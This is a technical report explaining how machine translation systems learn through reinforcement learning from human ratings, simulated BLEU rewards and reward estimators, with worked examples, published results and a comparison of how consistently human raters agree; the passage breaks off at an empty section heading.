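# Human ratings and simulated rewards in reinforcement learning for machine translation

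## Learning to translate from scores instead of reference translations

Reinforcement learning improves a machine translation system by scoring the translations it produces. The usual training method adjusts the system to reproduce *references*, which are translations written by people, as closely as it can. Reinforcement learning can work without references. The system translates a sentence, receives a score, and becomes more or less likely to translate that way again, depending on the score. The score may come from a person who rates the translation, a program that compares it with a reference, or a second model that predicts the rating a person would give.

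Early experiments often simulated ratings with a program, even though they were motivated by learning from people. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) envisioned a user tuning a translation system by rating its output, but their scores came from a program that used reference translations hidden from the learner. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) set out to show that success with computed scores carries over to ratings from real people. This report examines how much of that success carries over and what goes wrong.

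### Probabilities, word by word

*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) reproduces a Facebook rating screen. The screen shows the German sentence "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" above the machine translation "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", which the reader can rate from one to five stars.

A neural translation system builds such a translation one word at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the words already chosen. The probability of the whole translation $y$ for the source $x$ is the product:

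$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the word at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the words before it, and $\theta$ are the network's adjustable parameters. As a made-up example, suppose "heavy" has probability 0.8 as the first word, "thunderstorm" has probability 0.25 after "heavy", and the last three words are nearly certain. The full translation then has a probability of about 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over translations is called the *policy*, and training changes $\theta$ to make good translations more probable.

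Training on references directly raises the log-probability of each reference word, given the source and the reference words before it. Nearly all work on learning from scores begins with a system trained this way, the *starting model*, because there are so many possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, Nguyen and colleagues count about 10<sup>94</sup> possible translations of twenty words, almost all of them gibberish. A system with random parameters would produce gibberish that scores near zero, leaving nothing to reinforce. Training on references first makes its outputs good enough that some deserve better scores than others.

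When a system trains on reference translations, it always continues a correct beginning, but in use it continues its own output, mistakes included. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) mentions this mismatch, known as exposure bias, as a weakness of reference training that other researchers had already tackled with reinforcement learning. A score instead rates a translation that the system produced by continuing its own output, as it does in use.

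### One round of bandit feedback

In each round, the system receives a source sentence, produces one translation, and receives a score for it. It then adjusts its parameters slightly before the next round.

In *bandit feedback*, the system receives a score only for the translation it produced. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler who plays one machine learns what it pays but nothing about the others. The score doesn't include a correct translation, show where the mistakes are, or give any information about alternatives. This restriction matches what users can plausibly provide. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that someone using a commercial translation tool may rate the output on the screen but will not rate a long list of variants.

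Scores are attractive because they cost less to collect than reference translations. A skilled translator has to write a reference from scratch, while a bilingual reader can rate an existing translation much faster. Nguyen and colleagues note that even cheaper ratings are available from non-experts, some of whom may know only one of the two languages. A score contains far less information than a reference, so the hope is that collecting many more of them will make up for it. Sokolov and colleagues did not expect partial feedback to beat full references, and aimed at situations where references are missing.

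The system learns only from translations it has produced, so it has to vary its output by sampling from the policy instead of always picking the most probable translation. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one translation will rarely discover a better one, while a policy close to uniform shows users random strings. The starting model also helps here, since its probabilities favour sensible candidates but leave some room for others.

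### The objective and the update

The goal is a policy whose translations score well on average. Write $r(y)$ for the reward of translation $y$. The *expected reward* is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y),$$

averaged over source sentences as well. (Sokolov and colleagues minimise an expected loss, which is the same objective with the sign turned round.) Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over all possible translations and each would need a score. Its gradient, the direction in which to move $\theta$, has a more convenient form. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

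$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

A single translation sampled from the policy is enough to estimate the gradient of the expected reward. Multiplying the translation's reward by the gradient of its log-probability gives an estimate that is correct on average. This is the *policy gradient*, and the simplest algorithm built on it is called REINFORCE. The calculation uses only the reward's numerical value, so either a formula or a human rater can supply it.

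Reference training and the policy gradient both use the gradient of the log-probability. Reference training raises the probability of a human translation with full weight, while the policy gradient raises the probability of the system's own translation in proportion to its reward. Because one reward covers the whole sentence, every word receives the same weight, whether it is right or wrong. The system learns which words to prefer only over many rounds, as the same words appear in better and worse translations.

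Rewards between 0 and 1 create a difficulty. They are never negative, so every sampled translation gets a push upwards, bad ones included, if a smaller one. The standard remedy is a *reward baseline* $b$, usually the running average of past rewards, which the update subtracts:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma\,\big(r(y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of the step. Translations that score below average now lose probability. The subtraction leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one and $\nabla \log p$ therefore averages to zero under the policy. What it reduces is the scatter of individual updates around that direction.

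### One update on three candidates

Suppose the policy allows only three translations of the German sentence and, for simplicity, has one adjustable score for each, which a softmax converts into probabilities. A rater would give 0.9 to "heavy thunderstorm over the capital", 0.5 to "heavy storm over the capital", which omits the thunder, and 0.1 to "light thunderstorm over the capital", which reverses the meaning. If the policy assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the expected reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The reward baseline is also 0.5.

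In this round the system samples the "light" version and receives 0.1. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Translation | Reward if sampled | Probability before | After, without reward baseline | After, with reward baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy thunderstorm … | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| heavy storm … | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| light thunderstorm … | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

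The last column is calculated from the gradient of log p("light …") with respect to the three scores. For the sampled translation, the gradient is 1 minus its probability, and for each of the others it is the negative of its probability, which gives −0.2, −0.6 and +0.8. Multiplying these by the reward minus the baseline, 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, changes the scores by +0.08, +0.24 and −0.32. Converting the new scores back into probabilities gives 0.19, 0.68 and 0.13. Without the baseline, the multiplier would be +0.1 and the mistranslation would become more likely.

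The best translation lost a little probability in this round, because most of the probability taken from "light" went to the candidate the policy already favoured. The learner cannot tell that "thunderstorm" is better than "storm" until it samples "thunderstorm" and receives a score of 0.9. Starting from the original probabilities, that update would raise "thunderstorm" from 0.20 to 0.30. Averaged over all three possible samples, the update raises the first candidate and lowers the third, as it should, with or without the reward baseline. But the baseline reduces the total variance of the update from about 0.19 to 0.05. In a real network, unlike in this example, all sentences share the same parameters, so each update also changes translations that nobody has rated.

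### BLEU, for a corpus and for a sentence

If no rater is available, something has to supply the 0.9, the 0.5 and the 0.1. In the early studies it was usually BLEU or a close relative. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe BLEU as a measure of closeness to professional human translation. For each length $n$ from one to four words, it takes the share $p_n$ of the candidate's word sequences that also occur in a reference. A word repeated more often than in the reference earns no extra credit. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares times a brevity penalty $BP$, which drops below 1 when the candidates are shorter than the references:

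$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

If the reference is "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" and the candidate is "heavy storm over the capital", four of the candidate's five single words match, two of its four pairs, one of its three triples, and neither of its two four-word sequences. The last share makes the product zero, although only one word in the translation is debatable. This hardly matters over a whole test set, since BLEU adds up the matches of all sentences before it divides, but a score for a single sentence needs smoothing. Nguyen and colleagues, who use *sentence-BLEU* in place of ratings, add one to the matches and to the totals for sequences of two or more words. The shares become 4/5, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and the score is 0.53.

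The one wrong word in "light thunderstorm over the capital" is at the edge of the sentence, so it breaks fewer sequences. The shares are 4/5, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, giving a sentence-BLEU of 0.75, which is higher than the near-synonym's score. If these scores were used as the reward in the example above, with 1.0 for the candidate identical to the reference, they would average 0.67 under the policy, and an update on "light thunderstorm" would *raise* its probability.

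BLEU is still useful. Papineni and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the judgments of ten native English speakers on translations from Chinese. They compared five sources of translations, two of them human, averaged over fifty sentences. Errors on single sentences can cancel in such an average, and including human translators widens the range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A learner, however, receives its rewards one sentence at a time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use sentence-BLEU as the reward and add corpus-level BLEU on unseen text as a check on translation quality, because the corpus score agrees better with human judgment. Sentence-level and corpus-level scores are not interchangeable, even when both are reported on a scale of 0 to 100.

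### Where the reward comes from, and how it goes wrong

A *simulated reward* is a score computed against a reference translation that the learner cannot access. Developers use simulated rewards because a scoring program gives the same translation the same score every time, which makes experiments repeatable. The program can also score as many translations as training requires, and once the references are paid for, this feedback is practically free.

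Simulated rewards stand in for human ratings. Both are *direct rewards* when the learner uses them unchanged. But people can rate only a tiny number of translations compared with the millions of sentences in ordinary training, and the policy keeps producing new translations. The third option is therefore to train a *reward estimator*, also called a reward model, on the available ratings and use it to score whatever the policy produces. Its output is an *estimated reward*. An estimator can also be trained on simulated scores, and Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler trained both kinds to separate the effect of human raters from the effect of the estimator.

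Human ratings contain *rating noise*. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler call human rewards "complex and inconsistent signals". A sentence has many acceptable translations, and different people, or the same person on different days, will rate the same translation differently. If these deviations average out to zero, the policy gradient still has the correct direction on average, because the update is proportional to the reward. However, each update is less reliable, so learning needs more ratings. A consistent habit such as harshness shifts the rewards without scattering them, and the reward baseline absorbs the part of the shift that is the same for every translation.

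*Estimation error* is the gap between the estimator's score and the rating people would give on average. A fixed estimator repeats its mistake whenever the same translation comes up, so the error does not average out over rounds. If an estimator gave "light thunderstorm" 0.7 and scored the other two candidates correctly, the average estimated reward would start at 0.62, so samples of the mistranslation would at first reinforce it. The best translation, at 0.9, would still gain more on average, and once the average reward passed 0.7 the mistranslation would lose probability again. The damage lasts if the estimator ranks the wrong translation highest. If it gave "light thunderstorm" 1.0, long training would drive the policy towards the mistranslation. Noisy ratings also add to the error, since the estimator learns from them, but an estimator that generalises over many ratings may smooth some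 of the noise away. In 2020 Kreutzer and colleagues still listed the balance between added bias and reduced noise as something nobody had measured.

The third problem is *distribution shift*. An estimator learns from translations that some earlier system produced. As training changes the policy, its output can become unlike those translations, and the estimator's errors may then be much larger than tests on the original data suggested. To guard against this, Kreutzer and colleagues in 2018 used a sampling *temperature* of 0.5, which divides the network's word scores by 0.5 before they become probabilities and so concentrates sampling on the most likely words. In the example, the chance of starting with "light" would fall from 20% to about 6%. However, the best translation, "heavy thunderstorm over the capital", would also appear less often, in about 9% of samples instead of 20%.

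## Rewards computed against references, with and without simulated noise

Experiments with simulated rewards show how much a translation system can learn from single-number scores that contain no rating noise. Researchers can then add known amounts of noise and measure how much the system still learns.

### From reranked lists to neural translation

Sokolov and colleagues began this line of work with an experiment they presented at a conference in 2015. Their translation system was statistical, not neural. It supplied a list of 5,000 English candidates for each French sentence. The learner adjusted the 15 weights that determined which candidate ranked first, for features such as fluency, word order and length. The system had learned from proceedings of the European Parliament and had to adapt to news commentary. Training on sentence-BLEU scores raised its BLEU on unseen commentary from 25.8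 to 27.1.

That took about 4.3 million scores, from 100 passes over 43,194 sentences. No user could supply that many, so the speed of learning matters. Tuning the weights on references for just 1,057 sentences gave 28.5.

Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, compared how fast three objectives converge: the expected reward, a pairwise objective that needs only a comparison of two sampled translations, and a cross-entropy objective. In theory, cross-entropy should be fastest, because the number of rounds it needs to reach an accuracy of $\epsilon$ grows with $1/\epsilon$, against $1/\epsilon^2$ for the others (though the theory measures accuracy differently in the two cases). In the experiments, however, the pairwise objective converged fastest. The cross-entropy update divides by the probability of the sampled translation, so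 a probability of 0.01 multiplies the update by 100. The variance of this update was several orders of magnitude larger than that of the others, enough to cancel the theoretical advantage.

Kreutzer and colleagues applied bandit learning to neural translation in 2017. Their starting model, again trained on parliamentary French and English, gained 4.08 BLEU on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks by learning from simulated scores. These gains were probably larger because a neural policy can change the probability of every word, whereas the 2015 learner could only reorder a fixed list.

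They also set out when a reward baseline helps. If $X$ is the plain update and $Y$ is the part that the reward baseline subtracts, then

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X, Y).$$

The subtraction reduces the variance only if the covariance is more than half the variance of $Y$. For a reward baseline $b$, the average reward, weighted by the squared size of each gradient, must be more than $b/2$. Improbable translations have the largest gradients, so the condition can fail if they nearly always score close to zero.

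### One scored translation for each of 1.3 million sentences

*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a much larger test, a competition that Amazon and Heidelberg University ran at the Second Conference on Machine Translation (WMT 2017). Participants built starting models from about 5.5 million sentence pairs, mostly news and parliamentary text. Amazon's server then sent them 1,297,974 sentences from German product descriptions, one at a time. For each sentence, the server accepted one English translation and returned its sentence-BLEU score before sending the next.

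The organisers compared systems by cumulative reward, the sum of all the scores a system earned.

| System | Learned from | Cumulative reward | Average per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the German source | nothing | 64,482 | 0.05 |
| Neural starting model, unchanged | general text | 222,066 | 0.17 |
| Statistical system, unchanged | general text | 229,622 | 0.18 |
| Best online learner (neural) | general text, then scores | 237,663 | 0.18 |
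| Domain adaptation | general text chosen for its likeness to product text | 248,333 | 0.19 |
| Neural oracle | general text, then the product references | 780,580 | 0.60 |

The best online learner earned 7% more than the unchanged neural system, closing about 3% of the gap to the oracle. The oracle sets a high ceiling because it had trained on references for the sentences it translated. Even so, the gain is modest for 1.3 million scores, and other learners did worse. All three statistical learners earned less than the unchanged statistical system. Adding a reward baseline to the best neural learner had helped during development, but that version earned 212,703, less than the unchanged neural system. This may be partly because the average score was 0.17, so improbable translations could easily have earned less than half the average.

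Cumulative reward also reflects the loss from exploration, since a sampled translation is usually worse than the system's most probable one. Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*, measured this loss on the competition's development data. Their reinforcement learner started about 3 BLEU points behind and needed about 40,000 scored sentences to catch up. A bug spoiled its run on the main data, so the competition never tested it properly.

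The same University of Maryland team built the top system, which used domain adaptation and did not train on the scores. They trained one language model on untranslated German product sentences and another on the general text, and kept the training pairs whose German side was much more predictable for the product model than for the general one. This selection helped more than training on a score for every translation. Their entry was a random mixture of six systems, four of which used the selected data, and the best of the six averaged 0.20 per sentence.

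Learning from the scores also lowered corpus-level quality. The organisers inserted the same 4,000 test sentences into the stream at regular intervals. Sentence-BLEU on these sentences sometimes kept rising while corpus-level BLEU fell. The unchanged systems had higher corpus-level BLEU than the online learners throughout the main run.

### Correct translations with low scores

The competition's feedback contained no human inconsistency, but it was a poor measure of translation quality. The references came from Amazon's post-editors, who were instructed to make machine-translated product descriptions readable. They fixed typing errors, rewrote unusual abbreviations and removed irrelevant information. About half of the sentence pairs came from editors working from English into German. The organisers reversed these pairs, so the reference was the original English text, including any errors.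 One German phrase about strong, shiny nails had the reference "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine".

The German phrase "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden", describing a candle, had the reference translation "40 hour minimum burn time". The literal translation "burn time: at least 40 hours" is correct, but the competition's formula gives it about 0.02 because it shares only three words and one word pair with the reference, and no sequence of three or more words. The translation "4 hour minimum burn time" would receive 0.67, although it understates the burn time by a factor of ten.

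Repeating the round would not help, because the formula returns the same low score each time. A learner can pick up the editors' regular habits, such as expanding abbreviations, and deserves credit for that if the retailer wants them, but it cannot predict which words an editor happened to add or drop. The same translation could, however, earn different scores in different rounds, because the data contained duplicates and about 4% of the German sentences had more than one English reference.

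### An actor and a critic

In all of these experiments, the researchers trained the learner on the same score they used to evaluate it. In 2017, Nguyen and colleagues treated sentence-BLEU as an expert's true opinion. They trained the learner on a distorted version of this score but measured its progress with the undistorted one.

Their learning method, *advantage actor-critic*, differs from plain REINFORCE in how it sets the reward baseline. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second neural network that predicts, after each word, the reward the finished translation will probably receive. Each word then gets its own weight in the update, where $V$ is the critic's prediction from the source and the words so far:

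$$r(y) - V(y_{<t}).$$

In the earlier example, the policy gave "heavy thunderstorm", "heavy storm" and "light thunderstorm" probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and their rewards were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Before the first word, a perfect critic predicts the average reward, 0.5. After "light" it predicts 0.1, because only one continuation remains. If the policy samples the "light" version, the word "light" gets a weight of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and every later word gets 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Training therefore discourages only "light", whereas an ordinary reward baseline would also have discouraged "thunderstorm". After "heavy" the critic predicts 0.6, so in the best translation "heavy" gets 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 and "thunderstorm" gets 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3.

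In practice, the critic has to learn these predictions, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards received, first on samples from the starting model and then alongside the policy. The learner still needs a rating for every translation, so the critic is not a reward estimator. Errors in the critic make the updates noisier but do not change their average direction, because each prediction depends only on words already chosen. In an earlier design, the critic scored every possible next word and those scores replaced the ratings in the update, but this gave no reasonable results. Nguyen and colleagues note that such critics often overrate words the policy rarely tries.

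### Coarse, noisy and skewed ratings

Nguyen and colleagues distorted the true score $s$ in three ways. To imitate a scale with only a few steps, they rounded it:

$$s' = \frac{\text{round}(g\,s)}{g}.$$

With $g = 5$ there are six possible ratings, and the sentence-BLEU score of 0.53 for "heavy storm over the capital" becomes 0.6. With $g = 1$ the only possible ratings are 0 and 1.

To imitate raters who scatter around the true score, they drew the rating from a normal distribution with mean $s$ and variance $\lambda\,\sigma(s)^2$. They fitted $\sigma$ to human data from WMT, in which crowd workers had compared 7,200 machine translations with references and rated how well each preserved the meaning. Taking the average rating of each translation as the truth, they measured how far individual ratings strayed from it and fitted two straight lines. On a scale of 0 to 100,

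$$\sigma(s) = \begin{cases} 0.64\,s - 0.02 & \text{if } s < 50 \\ 67 - 0.67\,s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Ratings vary little at the ends of the scale and most in the middle. At a true score of 90 the standard deviation is 7 points, but near 50 it is 32 or 33, so a translation of middling quality can easily receive anything from 20 to 80. The factor $\lambda$ scales the variance, and $\lambda = 1$ matches the human data.

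Raters may also be harsh or generous across the board, which they imitated by raising the score to a power:

$$s' = s^{\rho}.$$

The rater is harsh when $\rho$ is above 1 and generous when it is below 1. With $\rho = 4$, a score of 0.3 shrinks to 0.008.

The experiments used TED talks, with German and Chinese as source languages and about 165,000 sentences to score in each. One pass with undistorted scores produced the following gains, compared with one more pass of ordinary training on the references for the same sentences.

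| | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence-BLEU × 100, starting model | 38.26 | 32.79 |
| Gain from scores | +2.82 | +1.08 |
| Gain from references | +0.07 | +0.36 |
| BLEU on unseen talks, starting model | 24.94 | 13.73 |
| Gain from scores | +1.82 | +0.86 |
| Gain from references | +1.48 | +1.18 |

Coarse ratings did little harm. With six or more steps, the learner gained as much sentence-BLEU as with exact scores, and even with ratings of only 0 or 1 it gained at least a point. Moderate skew also did little harm. The learner kept at least 90% of its gain for most values of $\rho$, though it lost 35% of its gain on Chinese at the harshest setting, $\rho = 4$.

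Of the kinds of simulated noise, variance reduced the learner's gain the most. The gain was unaffected at about a fifth of the variance in human ratings, but at the full human level it fell by about 30% in both languages, leaving roughly 2 of the 2.8 points on German. The gain shrank quickly as variance rose further, although the system still improved on its starting point at five times the human level. BLEU on unseen talks followed a similar pattern.

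### Why noise slows learning while skew redirects it

The policy gradient explains much of this pattern. Suppose a rater returns $r(y) + \varepsilon$ instead of the true reward $r(y)$, and the error $\varepsilon$ averages to zero for every translation. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) + \varepsilon - b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla J(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid y]\;\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla J(\theta),$$

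because the inner average is zero. The noise leaves the expected gradient exactly as it was. But it adds the following term to the total variance of the update, where $\sigma(y)$ is the standard deviation of the ratings for translation $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(y)^2\,\lVert\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\rVert^2\big].$$

In the example with three translations, the update had a variance of about 0.05 with the reward baseline and exact scores. If every rating had a standard deviation of 0.32, the noise would add 0.06, roughly doubling the variance, and the learner would need about twice as many ratings to estimate the gradient equally precisely. Noise that follows the curve fitted to human raters adds only 0.02, because ratings of the very good and the very bad translation then vary much less. When the number of ratings is fixed, as in the single pass that Nguyen and colleagues allowed,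 the learner makes less progress if its gradient estimates are less precise.

Averaging several ratings of the same translation also reduces the noise, but at a high price. The standard error of an average of $n$ independent ratings is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With a standard deviation of 32 points, a standard error of 3 points requires

$$n = \left(\frac{32}{3}\right)^2 \approx 114 \text{ ratings.}$$

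A learner makes better use of 114 ratings by spreading them over 114 sampled translations. Collecting them all for one translation removes nearly all the rating noise but leaves the variance from sampling only one translation. In the example, again with a standard deviation of 0.32, the gradient estimate would have a variance of about 0.054 if one translation received all the ratings, compared with 0.001 if each of 114 samples received one.

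Skew, by contrast, changes the objective. If the rater returns $r(y)^\rho$, the average update is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[r(y)^\rho]$, and more ratings only bring the learner closer to the maximum of this altered objective. For a single sentence, the best translation stays the best, because raising scores to a power preserves their order. But the policy uses the same parameters for every sentence, so it often has to trade quality on one against quality on another. Suppose one parameter setting scores 0.5 on each of two sentences, and another scores 0.8 and 0.1. The first has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.45. A harsh rater with $\rho = 2$ would reverse the order, with averages of 0.25 and 0.33. Harsh ratings also shrink the differences between low scores. With $\rho = 4$, the difference between 0.2 and 0.3 falls from 0.1 to less than 0.01, so the learner gets only a weak signal to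 prefer the better translation.

Rounding also changes the objective. With $g = 1$, the learner maximises the share of translations that score above one half, and ignores improvements that do not cross that threshold. With six steps, most improvements still change the reward, which fits the small losses Nguyen and colleagues found.

Their experiment gives more favourable results than would be seen in practice, because the simulated errors were independent from one rating to the next and depended only on the true score. Nguyen and colleagues expect real errors to depend on the sentence as well. If raters habitually undervalue free translations, their errors on those translations do not average to zero, which changes the objective as skew does. Collecting more ratings from the same people would not correct this. How far real raters agree is therefore as important as how widely their ratings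 scatter.

The data were also favourable, because over 95% of the sentences in the scoring phase had already appeared, with their references, in the starting model's training. This probably explains why another pass over the references added almost nothing to sentence-BLEU. The gains in sentence-BLEU therefore mostly show how well the learner could revise translations of familiar sentences. The gains on unseen talks, 1.82 and 0.86 BLEU, are better evidence of improved translation.

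### Do the gains come from the reward?

By 2018 researchers were applying reinforcement learning to strong general-purpose systems as well as to domain adaptation. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) described the training as unstable but reported the best result at that point on a standard Chinese–English test. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), improvements over strong systems were hard to obtain. It also mentions a 2016 case in which reinforcement learning raised BLEU but human evaluation showed no matching gain.

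Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward caused the BLEU gains. They trained a German–English system with BLEU as the reward, and BLEU on a separate test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, BLEU rose to 30.72.

A constant reward contains no information, and the expected update is zero. Choshen and colleagues suspected a side effect of sampling that they call the *peakiness effect*, in which the most probable options become even more probable. The three-translation example shows how this can happen with a reward of 1, a step size of 1 and no reward baseline. The policy samples the most probable translation, "heavy storm", in 60% of rounds, and each time its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.73. In the other 40% of rounds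 it falls to 0.35. The average probability hardly changes, but "heavy storm" gains in most rounds, and each gain makes it more likely to be sampled again. When Choshen and colleagues ran simulations with word probabilities from a real system, a single update was far more likely to raise the combined probability of the ten most probable words than to lower it.

They also doubted that the reward could correct many errors. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715, they gave the correct word a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable words a reward of 1 and all other words 0. After 100,000 updates, the correct word had become the most probable only when it had started in second place. When the real system's first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Their results suggest that reinforcement learning can correct an error when the right word is already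 close to the top, but rarely finds a word that had a low probability in the starting model.

The argument also affects how to read the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who measured sentence-BLEU on sampled translations. A policy that only becomes more concentrated will sample fewer odd outputs and score better without learning any new translations. Their gain shrank as the ratings got noisier, which would not obviously happen if the gain were only a side effect of sampling. However, some gain remained at five times the human variance, and they had no constant-reward control to show how much of the gain depended on the ratings.

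Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, ran that control with two starting models, using BLEU scores on German–English TED talks as rewards. One model had already trained on references for the same talks. The other had trained only on out-of-domain WMT data, so it could still learn something new from the talks. The table gives BLEU on unseen talks, averaged over three runs.

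| Training after the starting model | Already trained on the talks | New to the talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU as reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU minus a reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Five scored translations per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| References for the talks | not applicable | 29.38 |

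The reward clearly mattered for the system new to the talks. A constant reward made its translations worse at the usual step size and gained only 0.09 BLEU with steps a tenth of that size. Training the system on its own translations of the talks did not help either, which rules out exposure to new source sentences as the explanation for the improvement.

Peakiness does not explain the gains. The probability of the most likely word rose more under the constant reward (by 0.52) than under BLEU with a reward baseline (by 0.43). But the probability of the reference word rose by 0.10 under the informative BLEU reward and fell by 0.12 under the constant one.

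Negative rewards were also useful. Subtracting a reward baseline added almost 2 BLEU in the new domain. It also helped to move correct words out of the lowest ranks, which Choshen and colleagues had thought close to impossible. They had reported, by contrast, that subtracting a constant from the reward stopped their system from learning, and they took this as further evidence that the system had not been learning from the reward.

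The two papers disagree less than they seem to. When the reply's reinforcement learning used talks from the starting model's training data, no method gained more than about half a point, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer argue that there was little left to learn. Choshen and colleagues had also reused the starting model's training data, and their gain of 0.4 BLEU is small enough that it could easily have come from something other than the reward. The reply does not explain why a constant reward produced that gain in one experiment and only 0.01 in the other. The two teams used different data and network sizes, and neither tested the other's setup.

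The evidence therefore supports learning from informative scores when a system moves to a new domain. There is much less reason to trust small gains on familiar text unless a run with constant rewards fails to match them. The larger gains also started from a weak system, at 20.35 BLEU, and scoring one translation of each sentence recovered slightly less than half of the improvement that references would have given. Scoring five translations of each sentence recovered about three quarters, but bandit feedback provides a score for only one.

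## How consistently people rate translations

Nguyen and colleagues simulated raters whose errors were independent and averaged out to zero. Real raters have lasting habits and sometimes contradict themselves. Kreutzer and colleagues measured both effects in 2018, after an attempt to learn from eBay users' star ratings had failed, probably because the ratings were unreliable. They also tested a common belief that people judge more consistently when they compare two translations than when they score one.

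### Four hundred pairs of translations

Two systems translated German TED talks into English. One was general-purpose, and the other had been trained further on talks. The researchers discarded identical translations and kept sentences whose references had 20 to 40 words. From these they picked the 400 pairs that differed most in quality but least in length. They measured quality with chrF, a score based on the character sequences that a translation shares with its reference. This selection probably made the comparisons easier than usual, since two outputs of the same system often differ by only a few words.

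Sixteen raters scored the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). In the pairwise task, fourteen raters chose the better translation of each pair or stated no preference. All were university students with fluent or native German and English. They saw the German sentence but no reference translation, as a user of a translation tool would. The instructions didn't define a good translation, so each rater had to decide how to weigh a missing phrase against clumsy grammar.

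To check whether raters agreed with themselves, the researchers showed 100 of the pairs twice. The five-point task therefore had 1,000 items in five sections of 200, and the pairwise task had 500 items in five sections of 100. No item appeared twice in the same section, which made it harder for raters to repeat an answer from memory.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Raters who use only the middle of a scale will often give the same score by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing two kinds of disagreement:

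$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same translation. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the collection, whichever translations they belong to. If raters always agree, $D_o$ is zero and alpha is 1. Alpha is 0 if two ratings of the same translation differ as much as two ratings picked at random, and negative if they differ more. Squared differences suit five-point scores. For the pairwise choices, the researchers used a version of alpha for ranked categories. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on ratings, and at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

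Suppose three raters score the translations from the thunderstorm example.

| Translation | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy thunderstorm … | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| heavy storm … | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| light thunderstorm … | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Anna and Clara differ by one point on the first two translations and agree on the third, so $D_o = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67$. Their six ratings form 15 possible pairs, with an average squared difference of 1.6. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/1.6 = 0.58.

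Anna and Ben rank the translations in the same order with the same gaps between scores, but Ben always scores two points lower, so their observed disagreement is 2² = 4. The average squared difference over all 15 pairs of their ratings is also 4, so alpha is 0. An ordinary correlation between their ratings would be 1, because correlation ignores differences in level.

Alpha also depends on how much the translations vary in quality. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and the raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, alpha is about 1/(1 + 0.64) = 0.61. If the standard deviation of true quality were 0.5 points, the same raters would reach only 0.28. Agreement on translations from many different systems can therefore overstate how well people distinguish similar outputs of one policy.

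### Correcting for harsh raters

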